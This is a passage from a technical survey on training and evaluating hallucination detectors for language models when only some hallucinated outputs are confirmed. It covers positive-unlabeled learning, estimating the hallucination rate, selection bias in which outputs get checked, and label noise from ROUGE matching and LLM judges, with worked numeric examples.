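| Confirmed cases above the cutoff | Share of confirmed cases | Share of the pool | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 210 | 42% | 17.6% | 0.42 |
| 79 | 16% | 5.0% | 0.31 |
| 40 | 8% | 2.3% | 0.28 |
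| 11 | 2.3% | 0.56% | 0.25 |

With a pool of 10,000 answers and 90% confidence, the method would choose the cutoff in the first row and estimate π at 0.42, more than double the true rate. Irreducibility holds here, but 500 confirmed cases are too few for the method to take advantage of it. With an AUROC of 0.90, the estimate would be 0.27.

Garg and colleagues' experiments fit this pattern. In their main comparison, the true share was 0.5. Best bin estimation was off by 0.011 on film reviews, where a fine-tuned language model separates the classes well, and by 0.177 on an image task where a simple network reached only 62% to 67% accuracy. These figures make the method look more accurate than it would be in practice, because Garg and colleagues used true labels to decide when to stop training the classifier. On photographs of cats and dogs, the error was between 0.13 and 0.18 for best bin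 estimation, 0.29 for TIcE and 0.33 for KM2.

*Cost-Sensitive Unbiased Risk Estimation for Multi-Class Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) recommends a method by du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama that is meant to remove the upward bias by penalizing values of π that would make some region's remainder negative. But in Bekker and Davis's comparison of eight methods on 11 tabular datasets, this method had the largest average error, 0.37. TIcE had the smallest, 0.09, and KM2 averaged 0.10.

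### Independence as a substitute for a pure region

*Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence* (Hirose, Narahara and Kanamori, 2026) replaces irreducibility with the assumption that two features are independent within a class. Suppose two warning signs, such as a high probe score and disagreement between repeated answers, each appear in 10% of truthful answers, independently, so that 1% have both. Among hallucinated answers, 50% have each sign and 30% have both. If 20% of the pool is hallucinated (π = 0.20), each sign appears in 18% of the pool and both appear in 6.8%. The smallest ratio of pool frequency to hallucinated frequency is then 0.068/0.30 = 0.23, which overestimates π.

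The developer can instead look for the value of π at which the signs become independent among the remaining answers. At a trial value of 0.10, 4.2% of these answers have both signs, but independence predicts 2.1%. At 0.20, both figures are 1%.

Hirose and colleagues also show how to test the independence assumption statistically without labels from the missing class, whereas irreducibility is hard to verify. The independence assumption is doubtful for truthfulness detectors, since a hard question can cause both warning signs even when the answer is true. A second version of the method requires independence only among outputs that share a third feature, which could be question difficulty. Nobody appears to have tried either version on hidden states.

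### What a wrong π does to a detector

Suppose the developer trains with an assumed rate r in place of π. For outputs with features x, the PU risk gives the loss L₁ a weight of r · p_H(x) and L₀ a weight of p_U(x) − r · p_H(x), where p_H and p_U are the densities of hallucinated and all outputs. Dividing both by p_U(x) turns the weights into a and 1 − a, where

a = r · p_H(x) / p_U(x) = (r / π) · P(y = 1 | x)

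The logistic loss −a · log p − (1 − a) · log(1 − p) is smallest at p = a. A model flexible enough to fit every x separately therefore multiplies each true probability by r/π. If r = 0.28 and π = 0.20, the factor is 1.4, and an output with a 36% chance of being hallucinated gets a score of 0.5. The ranking stays the same, except that all outputs with a true probability above 0.71 tie at a score of 1.

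For a detector with an AUROC of 0.90 and normally distributed scores, this error would raise the number of hallucinated answers flagged at a threshold of 0.5 from about 1,110 to 1,360, and the number of false alarms from 380 to 710. An estimate that is too low lowers both numbers. With r = 0.10, every score is half what it should be, so only an output that is certain to be hallucinated reaches 0.5.

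The worst case is also less severe for estimates that are too high. Mansouri and Ben-David prove that, given enough data, training with an assumed rate of 0.28 when the true rate is 0.20 yields an error at most 1.8 times that of the best possible probe. For an assumed rate of 0.12, which is wrong by the same amount, the factor is 5, worse than the factor of 4 they guarantee with no estimate. Overlap biases the smallest ratio upward, which is the less harmful direction.

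A linear probe's ranking can change as well. Even if the true probability is a sigmoid of some linear score, 1.4 times that probability is not, so the probe can only approximate its target. Changing r changes where the approximation is poor, which may change the direction of w. Garg and colleagues point out that reweighting the classes hardly affects deep networks when the classes are separable, but this does not cover a linear probe on hidden states where the classes overlap.

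The direction of w stays the same for any value of r in two cases. The first is when both classes are normally distributed and differ only in their means. The second is when the penalty on large weights is very strong, because w then points from the average pool answer toward the average confirmed hallucination. A developer can check how much r affects the ranking in practice by training with several plausible values and comparing the results.

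### Checking a random sample

Bekker and Davis name two other ways to estimate π: from domain knowledge or from a small, fully labeled set. Domain knowledge is a weak basis for estimating π for language models. Du and colleagues suggest that π may be moderately small because most outputs are truthful, but Fujikawa and Sato measured hallucination rates of 45% and 67% on long answers.

A small random sample is more reliable. If staff check 200 of the 9,500 unchecked answers, they should find about 32 hallucinations, or 15.8%. The standard error is √(0.158 × 0.842 / 200) = 0.026, so the 95% margin is about ±5 percentage points. Including the 500 confirmed cases gives an estimate of 0.20 for π, with nearly the same margin. This method requires only a random sample and correct verdicts, not SCAR or irreducibility. Halving the margin takes four times as many checks. With 32 labeled answers, the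 number Park and colleagues used, the margin at π = 0.20 is about ±14 points.

If a developer checks 20 outputs chosen at random, the share of hallucinations among them differs from the true rate by less than 0.09 on average, whatever that rate is. This is about as accurate as TIcE, which had an average error of 0.09 in Bekker and Davis's tests. Those tests covered many datasets and label frequencies, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a developer who can check a few dozen random outputs has little reason to estimate π from PU data alone.

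The two approaches can also be combined. Zhu and colleagues correct the smallest ratio by multiplying it by the highest probability of hallucination, which someone can learn by labeling outputs in one region. A simple version works for any region, by the definition of conditional probability:

π = P(y = 1 | A) · P_U(A) / P_H(A)

Suppose the detector flags 22% of the unchecked outputs and 70% of the confirmed hallucinations. If staff check 200 of the flagged outputs at random and find that 64% are hallucinated, the estimate of π, the hallucinated share of all unchecked outputs, is 0.64 × 0.22 / 0.70 = 0.20, with a margin of about ±2.5 percentage points. This is half the margin from checking 200 outputs chosen at random from all the unchecked ones. But the 0.70 comes from confirmed cases, so this method needs SCAR, the assumption that those cases are a random sample of all hallucinations. If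 users mostly report errors that the detector also finds easy, 0.70 is too high and the estimate of π is too low.

### When the rate changes after training

A correct π can go out of date, for example because users start asking harder questions. If hallucinated outputs and truthful outputs each look the same as before and only their proportions change, statisticians call this label shift. The detector's ranking is still valid, but its probabilities are not. If the rate goes from π to π′, an output now has an even chance of being hallucinated if its old probability was

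π(1 − π′) / [π(1 − π′) + π′(1 − π)]

If the share of hallucinated outputs rises from 0.20 to 0.40, a developer who wants to flag outputs that are more likely false than true should lower the detector's threshold from 0.5 to 0.27. *Prior Shift Estimation for Positive Unlabeled Data* (Mielniczuk, Rejchel and Teisseyre, 2026) discusses this correction, but the formula as printed has π′(1 − π) in the numerator, which would raise the threshold to 0.73 even though hallucinations had become more common.

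The developer can estimate π′, the share of new outputs that are hallucinated, without checking any of them. Suppose the detector flagged 22% of the old pool and 70% of the confirmed hallucinations, and now flags 34% of new outputs. The flag rate for confirmed hallucinations is 48 points higher than the rate for the old pool and 36 points higher than the rate for new outputs. This gap is proportional to the share of truthful outputs, so that share has fallen to 36/48 = 75% of its old value. If it was 0.80, it is now 0.60, and π′ = 0.40.

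Mielniczuk and colleagues' estimator, TCPU, uses the same formula but replaces the flag rates with kernel averages of the features. They prove that its error shrinks with the square root of the size of the smallest of the three samples and grows as the classes become harder to separate. The proof assumes that π is known, though they estimated it with KM2 in their experiments. An error in π carries over to π′. In the example, starting from 0.28 instead of 0.20 gives a π′ of 0.46. The 25% fall in the truthful share does not depend on π, so a developer can track relative changes in that share without knowing the hallucination rate.

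All of this fails if the outputs within each class change too. A new version of the language model will usually have different hidden states, and new topics can lead to new kinds of error. Mrykhin and Malykh's plain probe was little better than guessing on unfamiliar datasets, so its flag rate there would be almost useless for estimating π′. The developer would have to check a new random sample.

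## When the checked outputs are not a random sample

Dividing naive scores by c, training with the PU risk and estimating π from confirmed cases all depend on SCAR, the assumption that people are equally likely to catch any hallucinated output. Suppose the 2,000 hallucinated answers in the running example are 1,000 obvious errors, such as a wrong capital city, and 1,000 subtle ones, such as a wrong dose of an uncommon drug. Users and staff catch 45% of the obvious errors and 5% of the subtle ones. The developer still has 500 confirmed hallucinations and c is still 0.25, but only 50 of the 500 are subtle errors, even though subtle errors make up half of all hallucinations.

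### How people choose what to check

*Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) contrasts that assumption, SCAR, with two less convenient cases. SCAR holds if staff pick answers at random and recognize every hallucination among them. Few organizations check this way, because most of the effort goes into checking true answers.

Under the "selected at random" (SAR) assumption, a hallucination's chance of getting a label depends only on its recorded features. The name is misleading, since reviewers may follow strict rules. A company might have staff read every answer about medication and hardly any about films, or check the answers that an older detector flags. According to Zhang and colleagues, human reviewers tend to check fluent or high-impact outputs and skip ambiguous ones. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues,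 2025) notes that paid raters may decline to rate very sensitive content. Complaints can also depend on recorded features. Bekker and Davis give the example of search ads, where clicks depend partly on an ad's position. Similarly, an error in the first line of a long answer probably draws more complaints than one in the tenth paragraph.

All other cases are "selected not at random". They include cases where whether an output gets checked depends on whether it is true, in ways the features do not capture. For example, someone who asks a chatbot about their own employer can tell when the answer is false, even if true and false answers have nearly identical hidden states.

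PU learning already accounts for true answers drawing no complaints. Bias from checking answers selectively based on whether they are true is worse when people also confirm true answers and the developer treats all the verdicts as a representative sample. Suppose 100 answers have the same features and 20 of them are hallucinated. An expert checks the answers that seem wrong, which include 10 of the 20 hallucinated answers and 10 of the 80 true ones. A probe trained on these verdicts learns that such answers are hallucinated 50% of the time, when the right figure is 20%. If the expert had chosen answers using only the features, 20% of the checked answers would have been hallucinated on average.

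Training a detector on outputs that were not chosen at random for checking is an instance of the selective labels problem. Researchers have studied this problem mainly in lending, hiring and bail, where an outcome becomes known only if someone approves the loan, hires the applicant or releases the defendant. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes a model trained on such outcomes as estimating P(Y | X, D = 1), where Y is the outcome, X is the case's features and D = 1 means that a person selected the case. The developer wants P(Y | X), which covers the unselected cases too. Evaluation has the same problem. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the test data come from the decision system that the new one is meant to improve.

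Some claims never get a verified label. If a model invents what two people said in an unrecorded conversation, only those two people can show that it is wrong, and e(x) is 0.

### Subtle errors under the SCAR correction

The naive probe gives a score of 0.45 to an answer that is certain to be an obvious error, and 0.05 to one that is certain to be a subtle error. Dividing these scores by c = 0.25 gives 1.8 and 0.2. A probability can't be 1.8, so the developer can tell that SCAR does not hold.

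But the developer sees this warning only if the 0.25 came from somewhere else, such as a random sample. Elkan and Noto estimate c as the average naive score of the confirmed cases, which here is 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.41. Dividing by 0.41 gives 1.10 for the obvious error, which could be mistaken for estimation noise, and 0.12 for the subtle one.

The estimators of π remove the warning altogether, because their results look reasonable even when they are wrong. Suppose the hidden states separate obvious errors, subtle errors and truthful answers perfectly. The region of obvious errors then contains 10% of the pool and 90% of the confirmed cases, so the smallest ratio of pool share to confirmed share is 0.10/0.90 = 0.11, and the developer estimates π at 0.11 instead of 0.20. The matching value of c is 0.45. Obvious errors get a probability of 1 and subtle errors get 0.11, which amounts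 to counting 889 of the 1,000 subtle errors as truthful.

Any set of confirmed and unchecked outputs is compatible with SCAR for some value of c, since the developer can always set c to the highest naive score. A test of SCAR therefore needs a further assumption about π or the classes. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) is about testing SCAR.

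The ranking also gets worse, which did not happen under SCAR. An answer with a 20% chance of being an obvious error has a naive score of 0.20 × 0.45 = 0.09, so it ranks above an answer that is certain to be a subtle error, which scores 0.05. Staff who work down the list will read many true answers before they reach the subtle errors.

### Weighting by the checking probability

A confirmed hallucination with checking probability e stands for 1/e hallucinations on average, of which 1/e − 1 are still among the unchecked outputs. If e(x) is known, Bekker and colleagues enter each confirmed case twice: as hallucinated with weight 1/e, and as truthful with weight 1 − 1/e. The second weight is negative and cancels the hallucinations that the unchecked outputs contribute under the label 0. With L₁ and L₀ for the two losses as before, the risk over n outputs is

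R = (1/n) · { Σ_confirmed [ L₁/e(x) + (1 − 1/e(x)) · L₀ ] + Σ_unchecked L₀ }

In the running example, the weights recover the right number of answers in each class:

| | Number | e(x) | Weight as hallucinated | Total | Weight as truthful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed, obvious | 450 | 0.45 | 2.22 | 1,000 | −1.22 | −550 |
| Confirmed, subtle | 50 | 0.05 | 20 | 1,000 | −19 | −950 |
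| Unchecked | 9,500 | – | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9,500 |
| All | 10,000 | – | – | 2,000 | – | 8,000 |

Truthful outputs are never labeled in this setting, so the usual survey method of weighting each observed case by one over its chance of being observed doesn't work alone. If e(x), the chance that a hallucination is labeled, is the same for all hallucinations, the formula reduces to the unbiased positive-unlabeled (PU) risk, with the confirmed hallucinations returned to the unlabeled pool.

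Bekker and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average when e(x) is correct. A developer who uses 0.25 for every output counts the 450 obvious errors as 1,800 and the 50 subtle ones as 200. The total is still 2,000, so a developer who knows π would still not notice the mistake. Setting e(x) too low tends to be worse than setting it too high. Using 0.025 for subtle errors instead of 0.05 would count the 50 confirmed cases as 2,000, which is 1,000 too many, while using 0.10 would count them as 500, which is 500 too few.

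Small checking probabilities cause problems even when the developer knows them exactly. They make estimates noisier. The number of subtle errors that people catch will vary by about 7 around the average of 50, so multiplying it by 20 to estimate the total of 1,000 gives a standard error of 138. For obvious errors, the standard error is 35. Small checking probabilities also increase the incentive to memorize confirmed cases. When the probe gives a confirmed case a very high score z, that case contributes roughly (1 − 1/e)z to the risk, where e is its checking probability. This is −1.22z for an obvious error and −19z for a subtle one, so memorizing a subtle error lowers the risk by about 16 times as much.

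### Estimating the checking probability

Developers rarely know e(x), and they can't learn it from confirmed and unchecked outputs without a further assumption. Suppose 1,000 answers have similar hidden states and 50 of them are confirmed hallucinations. Developers would see the same data if all 1,000 were hallucinated and people caught 5% of them, or if about 111 were hallucinated and people caught 45%.

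Bekker and colleagues assume that e(x) depends on fewer features than the classifier does. This is often plausible, since users who complain don't see hidden states. Suppose all the obvious errors occur in 8,000 answers on everyday topics, all the subtle ones occur in 2,000 answers on specialist topics, and the catch rate depends only on the topic. SCAR then holds within each topic, and the developer can apply the earlier methods to each one separately. But each topic needs its own estimate of π, with all the assumptions that requires, and the specialist topics have only 50 confirmed cases. Each additional feature that affects checking also multiplies the number of groups.

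To avoid splitting the data, Bekker and colleagues fit the classifier f(x) and the checking model e(x) together by expectation-maximization (EM), which alternates between two steps. The first step uses the current models to calculate the chance that each unchecked output is hallucinated, which is Elkan and Noto's weight v with e(x) in place of c:

f(x) · (1 − e(x)) / (1 − f(x) · e(x))

If the classifier gives an answer a 0.5 chance of being hallucinated (f = 0.5) and no user complains, the chance drops to 0.35 when users report 45% of such hallucinations (e = 0.45), but only to 0.49 when they report 5% (e = 0.05). The absence of a complaint is therefore some evidence of truth on an everyday topic, where e is higher, and almost none on a specialist one. The second step retrains the classifier with these chances as weights. It also retrains the checking model to predict which outputs have labels,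 weighting each output by its chance of being hallucinated.

On eight datasets, this method ranked significantly better than the naive classifier and than SCAR methods that estimated π with KM2 or TIcE. The naive classifier sometimes beat the SCAR methods, which had to flag the right proportion of examples but sometimes flagged the wrong ones. The tests favored EM, however, because Bekker and colleagues simulated the labeling using features they had added for the purpose, identified those features for the method, and kept e(x) between 0.2 and 0.8, which is much easier than a catch rate of 5%. Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026) also point out in *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* that EM methods are not guaranteed to find the true classifier.

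Others replace the restriction on features with a different assumption:

- Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022), in *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data*, assume that f(x) and e(x) are both logistic functions with different weights, and show that the weights can then be identified. This suits a linear probe, which is logistic already. But the data reveal only the product f(x) · e(x), which is the same in either order, so the developer has to decide which factor describes hallucination and which describes checking.
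- Kato, Teshima and Honda (2019), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with a Selection Bias*, assume that outputs more likely to be hallucinated are also more likely to carry a label. The naive ranking is then correct, and a developer who knows π can flag that share of outputs from the top. This holds if people catch the clearest errors most often. It fails in the example, where an answer with a 20% chance of being an obvious error outranks a certain subtle one.
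- Kumagai and colleagues require a confidence score for each confirmed case: the probability that an output with those features is hallucinated. Dividing the naive score by this confidence gives e(x). If a confirmed dosage error has a naive score of 0.04 and a confidence of 0.8, then e(x) is 0.05. The best ranking is still recoverable if the scores are too high or too low, provided they put the cases in the right order.

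Kumagai and colleagues suggest taking confidence scores from several annotators, existing classifiers or language models. For truthfulness this is somewhat circular, because anyone who can already rank outputs by how likely they are to be hallucinated has less need for a new detector. It makes more sense when the scores come from an expensive process, such as a panel of experts or an LLM judge with web search, that is practical for 500 confirmed cases but not for all of a model's outputs.

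Better records can make some of these assumptions unnecessary. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) describes doctors who test both ill and healthy patients but store only the positive results. A company that logs confirmed hallucinations but discards the reviews that found no error makes the same mistake. Keeping those reviews would give it labels from both classes and show which outputs someone had examined. When labels come from complaints, the closest equivalent is a log of which answers users opened. *Automatic Debiased Learning from Positive, Unlabeled, and Exposure Data* (2023) uses such records to correct for selection, assuming that exposure is unrelated to the truth once the features are known.

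### A test on medical records

Most tests of these methods use simulated labeling, because real data rarely include the truth about unlabeled cases. The UK Biobank is an exception, because this research project took blood from every participant at enrollment, whether or not a doctor had asked for a test. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) compares the blood results with the medical records of 186,449 people. The records showed no diagnosis or treatment for 19% of people with blood values in the diabetes range, 32% of those in the chronic kidney disease range and 62% of those in the anemia range. In some of these cases, a doctor may have decided that a borderline value did not need a diagnosis.

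The SCAR assumption clearly failed. Jeong and colleagues used features such as age and recent doctor visits to predict which people with diabetes-range values would already have a record. In the tenth of cases with the lowest predictions, 20% had one, compared with 98% in the highest tenth.

They then trained one model on recorded diagnoses and another on the blood results, and used each to choose which people without a recorded diagnosis to test. When 10% could be tested, the model trained on records found 26% fewer cases of diabetes, 23% fewer of kidney disease and 29% fewer of anemia than the model trained on blood results. Non-white participants accounted for the whole gap in diabetes. The model trained on records found 32% of their unrecorded cases, while the model trained on blood results found 89%. For anemia, a model trained to predict later diagnoses was the best of four at predicting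 them but the worst at finding people who had low hemoglobin at enrollment. A developer who judges detectors by how well they predict future complaints could similarly choose one that is poor at finding false outputs.

Correcting for the recording probability helped in most cases but did not always close the gap. Jeong and colleagues used the blood results to estimate that probability, so they didn't need the assumptions that PU data alone would require. Even when they used blood results for only a random 10% of the training participants, for diabetes and kidney disease training directly on those results did as well as the correction, and for anemia it did better. This suggests that a developer with enough random checks to estimate e(x) well should consider training on them directly. But that 10% was on the order of 15,000 people. Few developers can check that many answers, and the comparison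 might differ with a few hundred.

### Doubly robust estimates

If reviewers record both kinds of verdict and choose outputs by their features, the developer can combine weighting with prediction. Let m(x) be a prediction of the chance that an output is hallucinated, perhaps from an LLM judge, and let q(x) be the chance that reviewers check an output with features x, whether it is true or not. The doubly robust estimate of the hallucination rate is

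π̂ = average of m(x) + average of [ checked / q(x) ] · (y − m(x))

Both averages run over all outputs, and "checked" is 1 or 0. The second term corrects the prediction wherever the verdicts disagree with it.

Suppose staff check 400 of the 8,000 everyday answers and find 50 hallucinations, and check 40 of the 2,000 specialist answers and find 20. The simple share is 70/440, or 16%, which is too low because specialist answers are underrepresented among those checked. Suppose also that the judge is right on average about everyday answers but predicts a hallucination rate of 30% for specialist answers, where the true rate is 50%. The judge's predictions then total 1,000 + 600 = 1,600 hallucinations, which is also 16%. For the 40 checked specialist answers, the judge predicted 12 hallucinations and staff found 20. Dividing the difference of 8 by q = 0.02, the share of specialist answers checked,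 adds 400 hallucinations, which brings the total to 2,000 and gives the correct rate of 20%. If the judge had been right on average about both topics, there would have been no average difference to correct, and a wrong value of q would not have biased the estimate, so the estimate is off on average only when both m(x) and q(x) are wrong.

Guerdan and colleagues tested a version of this approach on ratings of chatbot conversations, simulating the selection and changing the type of conversation at the same time. Their 95% confidence intervals contained the true average rating in 93% of trials on one dataset and 86% on another. With weighting alone, the intervals contained it in 0% and 7% of trials. Weighting is unstable when the selection probabilities are small, and those probabilities are hard to estimate from text. Guerdan and colleagues had to compress each exchange to 15 numbers, and they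 learned the weights directly instead of dividing one estimate by another. The conventional doubly robust method does divide, and its intervals contained the true average in 82% and 32% of trials.

These estimates measure average quality and do not produce a detector. Developers can use the same idea to measure the error of an existing detector, as *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) does for prediction models in hospitals. Both uses require verdicts on true outputs too, so complaints alone are not enough.

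### When the choice depends on the truth

None of this works if reviewers act on information that is missing from x and related to the truth. The features then can't explain the reviewers' choices, and Ulichney and Coston note that the observed data cannot show whether this is happening. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption* calls modeling impossible when labeling depends on unobserved variables. That is too strong if the developer can check some outputs at random, because a random sample would reveal the average e(x) for each kind of output, which is all the weights require.

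Without a random sample, the developer may only be able to find a range for the hallucination rate, π. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives such ranges for cases where the decision-maker sees more than the algorithm does. In a simple version, a reviewer receives 1,000 random answers, checks 400 and finds 120 hallucinations. π is then between 12%, if none of the 600 unchecked answers are hallucinations, and 72%, if all of them are. If a second reviewer receives another random 1,000, checks 800 and finds 180, the range is 18% to 38%. Because both reviewers received random answers, the narrower range applies to all the answers. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses differences between decision-makers to train classifiers in this situation.

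User ratings are probably the most common labels of this kind. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, studied how far these ratings can mislead a developer about a model's average quality. They used responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 10, and counted the 62% that scored 7 or more as satisfactory. They then simulated users who left a thumbs-up or thumbs-down at rates that varied by topic, with dissatisfied users more likely to leave a rating. The table shows how many percentage points each estimate was off, depending on how many times as likely dissatisfied users could be as satisfied users to leave a rating in any topic.

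| Highest ratio | Simple average of ratings | Weighted by topic | Bayesian models with weak priors | Bayesian model with informed priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 1–11 | 12.5 |
| 3:1 | 18 | 12 | 13–27 | 4.4 |
| 10:1 | 36 | 25 | 22–33 | 7.7 |
| 30:1 | 43 | 31 | 16–36 | 12.9 |

The abstract gives the error of the simple average as 25 to 43 points, but the detailed results include errors as low as 2.5 points. Weighting by topic is almost exact in the first row, where response rates depend only on the topic, but is off by 12 to 31 points in the other rows, where the rates also depend on whether the response was good.

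The models with weak priors fail because they have to estimate three unknowns for each topic, the quality and the two response rates, from only two numbers, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down counts. Suppose 1,000 responses on a topic receive 30 thumbs-up and 70 thumbs-down. These counts would fit exactly if 30% of the responses were satisfactory and 10% of users gave feedback, whether satisfied or not. They would also fit exactly if 60% were satisfactory, with 5% of satisfied users and 17.5% of dissatisfied users giving feedback.

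The informed model adds prior knowledge of the feedback channel: about 7% of satisfied users respond, and dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to. This kept the error between 4 and 13 points. But when response rates didn't differ, the informed model did worse than the simple average, because its prior assumed a difference. The test also favored the informed model, because 7% was exactly the average rate in the simulation. A real developer sees only how many thumbs-up arrive per model response, and must guess the share of satisfied users to estimate their response rate. In 50 repeated simulations at 10:1, the 95% intervals always contained the true quality, but they were typically 40 points wide.

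The simulated users also never misjudged a response. A real user who believes a hallucinated answer may give it a thumbs-up, and no model of response rates corrects that error. Morandi and Viswanathan estimate average quality, so their results do not show whether the same priors would help train a detector to find individual hallucinations.

### Outputs that nobody can check

Every correction in this section fails where e(x) = 0. Suppose people caught none of the 1,000 subtle errors. There would be no confirmed subtle error to weight, and the data would look the same if those 1,000 outputs were true. Joint estimation would still produce an answer, because a logistic model of e(x) never reaches zero, but it would be extrapolated from the errors people do catch. A doubly robust estimate would have only the prediction m(x) for these outputs, with no verdicts to correct it. Kumagai and colleagues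 explicitly assume that e(x) is above zero for practically all positives, and Ulichney and Coston require the probability of a verdict to stay above a fixed minimum.

A tiny probability is hardly better. With e(x) = 0.001, people would catch one of the 1,000 subtle errors on average. They would have a 37% chance of catching none, and any error they did catch would get a weight of 1,000.

Some claims have zero chance of being checked only because of cost. A company can fix this by hiring reviewers who read Finnish, or by giving its staff access to the internal documents that a model summarizes. Other claims can't be checked no matter how much the company spends, and a similar problem occurs in medicine. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies neurological patients for whom a treatment decision determines whether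 anyone learns if they would have recovered. It evaluates models with standard measures on patients whose outcome is certain, and against experts' guesses on the rest. A developer could likewise report two separate results for a detector, its accuracy on claims that people can check and its agreement with experts on the rest.

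## Wrong labels from judges, string matching and annotators

The corrections so far adjust for which outputs people check, but they assume the labels are correct. String matching, LLM judges and human annotators all make mistakes. How much these mistakes harm a detector depends on how many outputs are mislabeled and which ones.

### Class-conditional and input-dependent noise

Write ỹ for the label an output receives, which may differ from the true y. A labeler calls some hallucinated outputs truthful, at a rate ρ₁, and some truthful outputs hallucinated, at a rate ρ₀. The noise is class-conditional if each rate is the same for every output in its class. The share of outputs with features x that get the label 1 is then

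P(ỹ = 1 | x) = ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁) · P(y = 1 | x)

Suppose a judge misses 20% of hallucinated answers and flags 30% of truthful ones. The formula becomes 0.30 + 0.50 · P(y = 1 | x), which maps probabilities to the range from 0.30 to 0.80 and preserves their ranking. An answer with a 0.40 probability of being hallucinated gets a score of 0.50, and a developer who knows the two rates can convert it back. Confirmed complaints under SCAR are the special case where ρ₀ = 0 and ρ₁ = 1 − c.

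The noise is input-dependent if the rates also vary with the output. Suppose the judge flags 95% of obvious errors, 20% of subtle ones, and 25% of correct answers on specialist topics, because those answers are full of qualifications. A probe trained on these labels learns to score a correct specialist answer at 0.25 and an output that is certainly a subtle error at 0.20, so it ranks the correct answer as more likely to be wrong. More labels from the same judge would average out class-conditional mistakes but would reinforce this incorrect ranking.

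Input-dependent noise is also harder to correct, because the developer needs ρ₀ and ρ₁ for every kind of output and can't estimate them from the noisy labels. If a quarter of the answers in a group of similar answers are labeled 1, the labels could be right and a quarter hallucinated, or none could be hallucinated and the judge wrong about a quarter of them. A few hundred randomly chosen, verified outputs are enough to estimate the two overall rates that the standard loss corrections use, but too few to estimate a separate pair for every topic, length and style.

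### Word overlap with a reference answer

Mrykhin and Malykh used substring matching on TriviaQA. If the reference answer is "Paris", this method marks "the French capital" wrong and "not Paris but Lyon" right. ROUGE-L allows partial matches. It finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order, and combines the fractions of each text that this sequence makes up into an F1 score. Researchers commonly count an answer as hallucinated if it scores below 0.3.

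This rule is biased against long answers. If the reference is one word and an answer of n words contains it, the score is 2/(n + 1), which is below 0.3 for any answer of six words or more. "He was born in the French capital, Paris" scores 0.22 and gets the label "hallucinated". ROUGE-L can also give a false answer a high score. If the reference is "in July 1969", the answer "in July 1968" scores 0.67.

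*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measured how much these labels distort hallucination detectors' scores. It evaluated six detectors that need no training labels, first against ROUGE-L labels and then against labels from GPT-4o mini, which compared each answer with the reference. The table gives the AUROC of four of the detectors on questions people had typed into Google.

| Detector | Mistral 7B, ROUGE | Mistral 7B, judge | Llama 3.1 8B, ROUGE | Llama 3.1 8B, judge |
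|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (how improbable the model found its own words) | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.709 | 0.700 |
| Eigenscore (how much the hidden states of repeated answers vary) | 0.873 | 0.669 | 0.816 | 0.686 |
| eRank (how many dimensions the hidden states occupy) | 0.925 | 0.678 | 0.825 | 0.632 |
| Semantic entropy (how much repeated answers differ in meaning) | 0.836 | 0.729 | 0.778 | 0.742 |

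The drop of up to 45.9% reported in the abstract is for perplexity on Mistral, and it is calculated relative to the lower score. Relative to the original score of 0.852, the drop is 31%. The conclusion mentions steep drops across all methods, but some scores rose. On Llama, perplexity's average score over three datasets rose from 0.715 with ROUGE labels to 0.725 with the judge's labels.

To find out which labels were better, three people assessed 200 of Mistral's answers. They confirmed 40% of the hallucinations that ROUGE flagged and 74% of those that the judge flagged. Each method caught 96% of the real hallucinations. The precision figures are for a deliberately difficult sample with many answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed. On the full datasets, the judge agreed with 73% of ROUGE's hallucination labels for Llama and 63% for Mistral.

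ROUGE's errors are input-dependent because they vary heavily with answer length. Answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below the threshold, whether or not they were true. Eigenscore and eRank also correlate closely with length (between 0.76 and 0.89), so they can do well against ROUGE labels without detecting falsehood. Repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers four times, without changing the content, raised the measured AUROC from 0.852 to 0.964.

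Supervised probes can benefit in the same way. In *Reasoning Denoiser* by Fang, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues (2026), a probing method had an AUROC of 0.951 on TruthfulQA with ROUGE labels, but 0.864 and 0.851 with labels from two different LLM judges. On mathematics problems, the ROUGE figure fell between those for the two judges. The choice of judge made an even larger difference for a rival detector, which scored 0.808 on TruthfulQA with one judge's labels and 0.652 with the other's.

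### LLM judges

An LLM judge can recognize a paraphrase, but its accuracy varies greatly from task to task. Fujikawa and Sato tested GPT-5 mini on 2,000 human-labeled TruthfulQA answers, and it agreed with 95.3% of the labels they kept. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) found that their judge agreed with human annotators on only 74.9% of answers in TRIVIA+, a benchmark of answers to questions about a supplied passage. They used an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the difference in judges may explain part of the gap.

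Overall agreement can also be misleading when few outputs are invalid. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models judge feedback that models had written on 366 faulty student programs. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would be right 91% of the time, compared with 92.5% for a judge that accepted everything.

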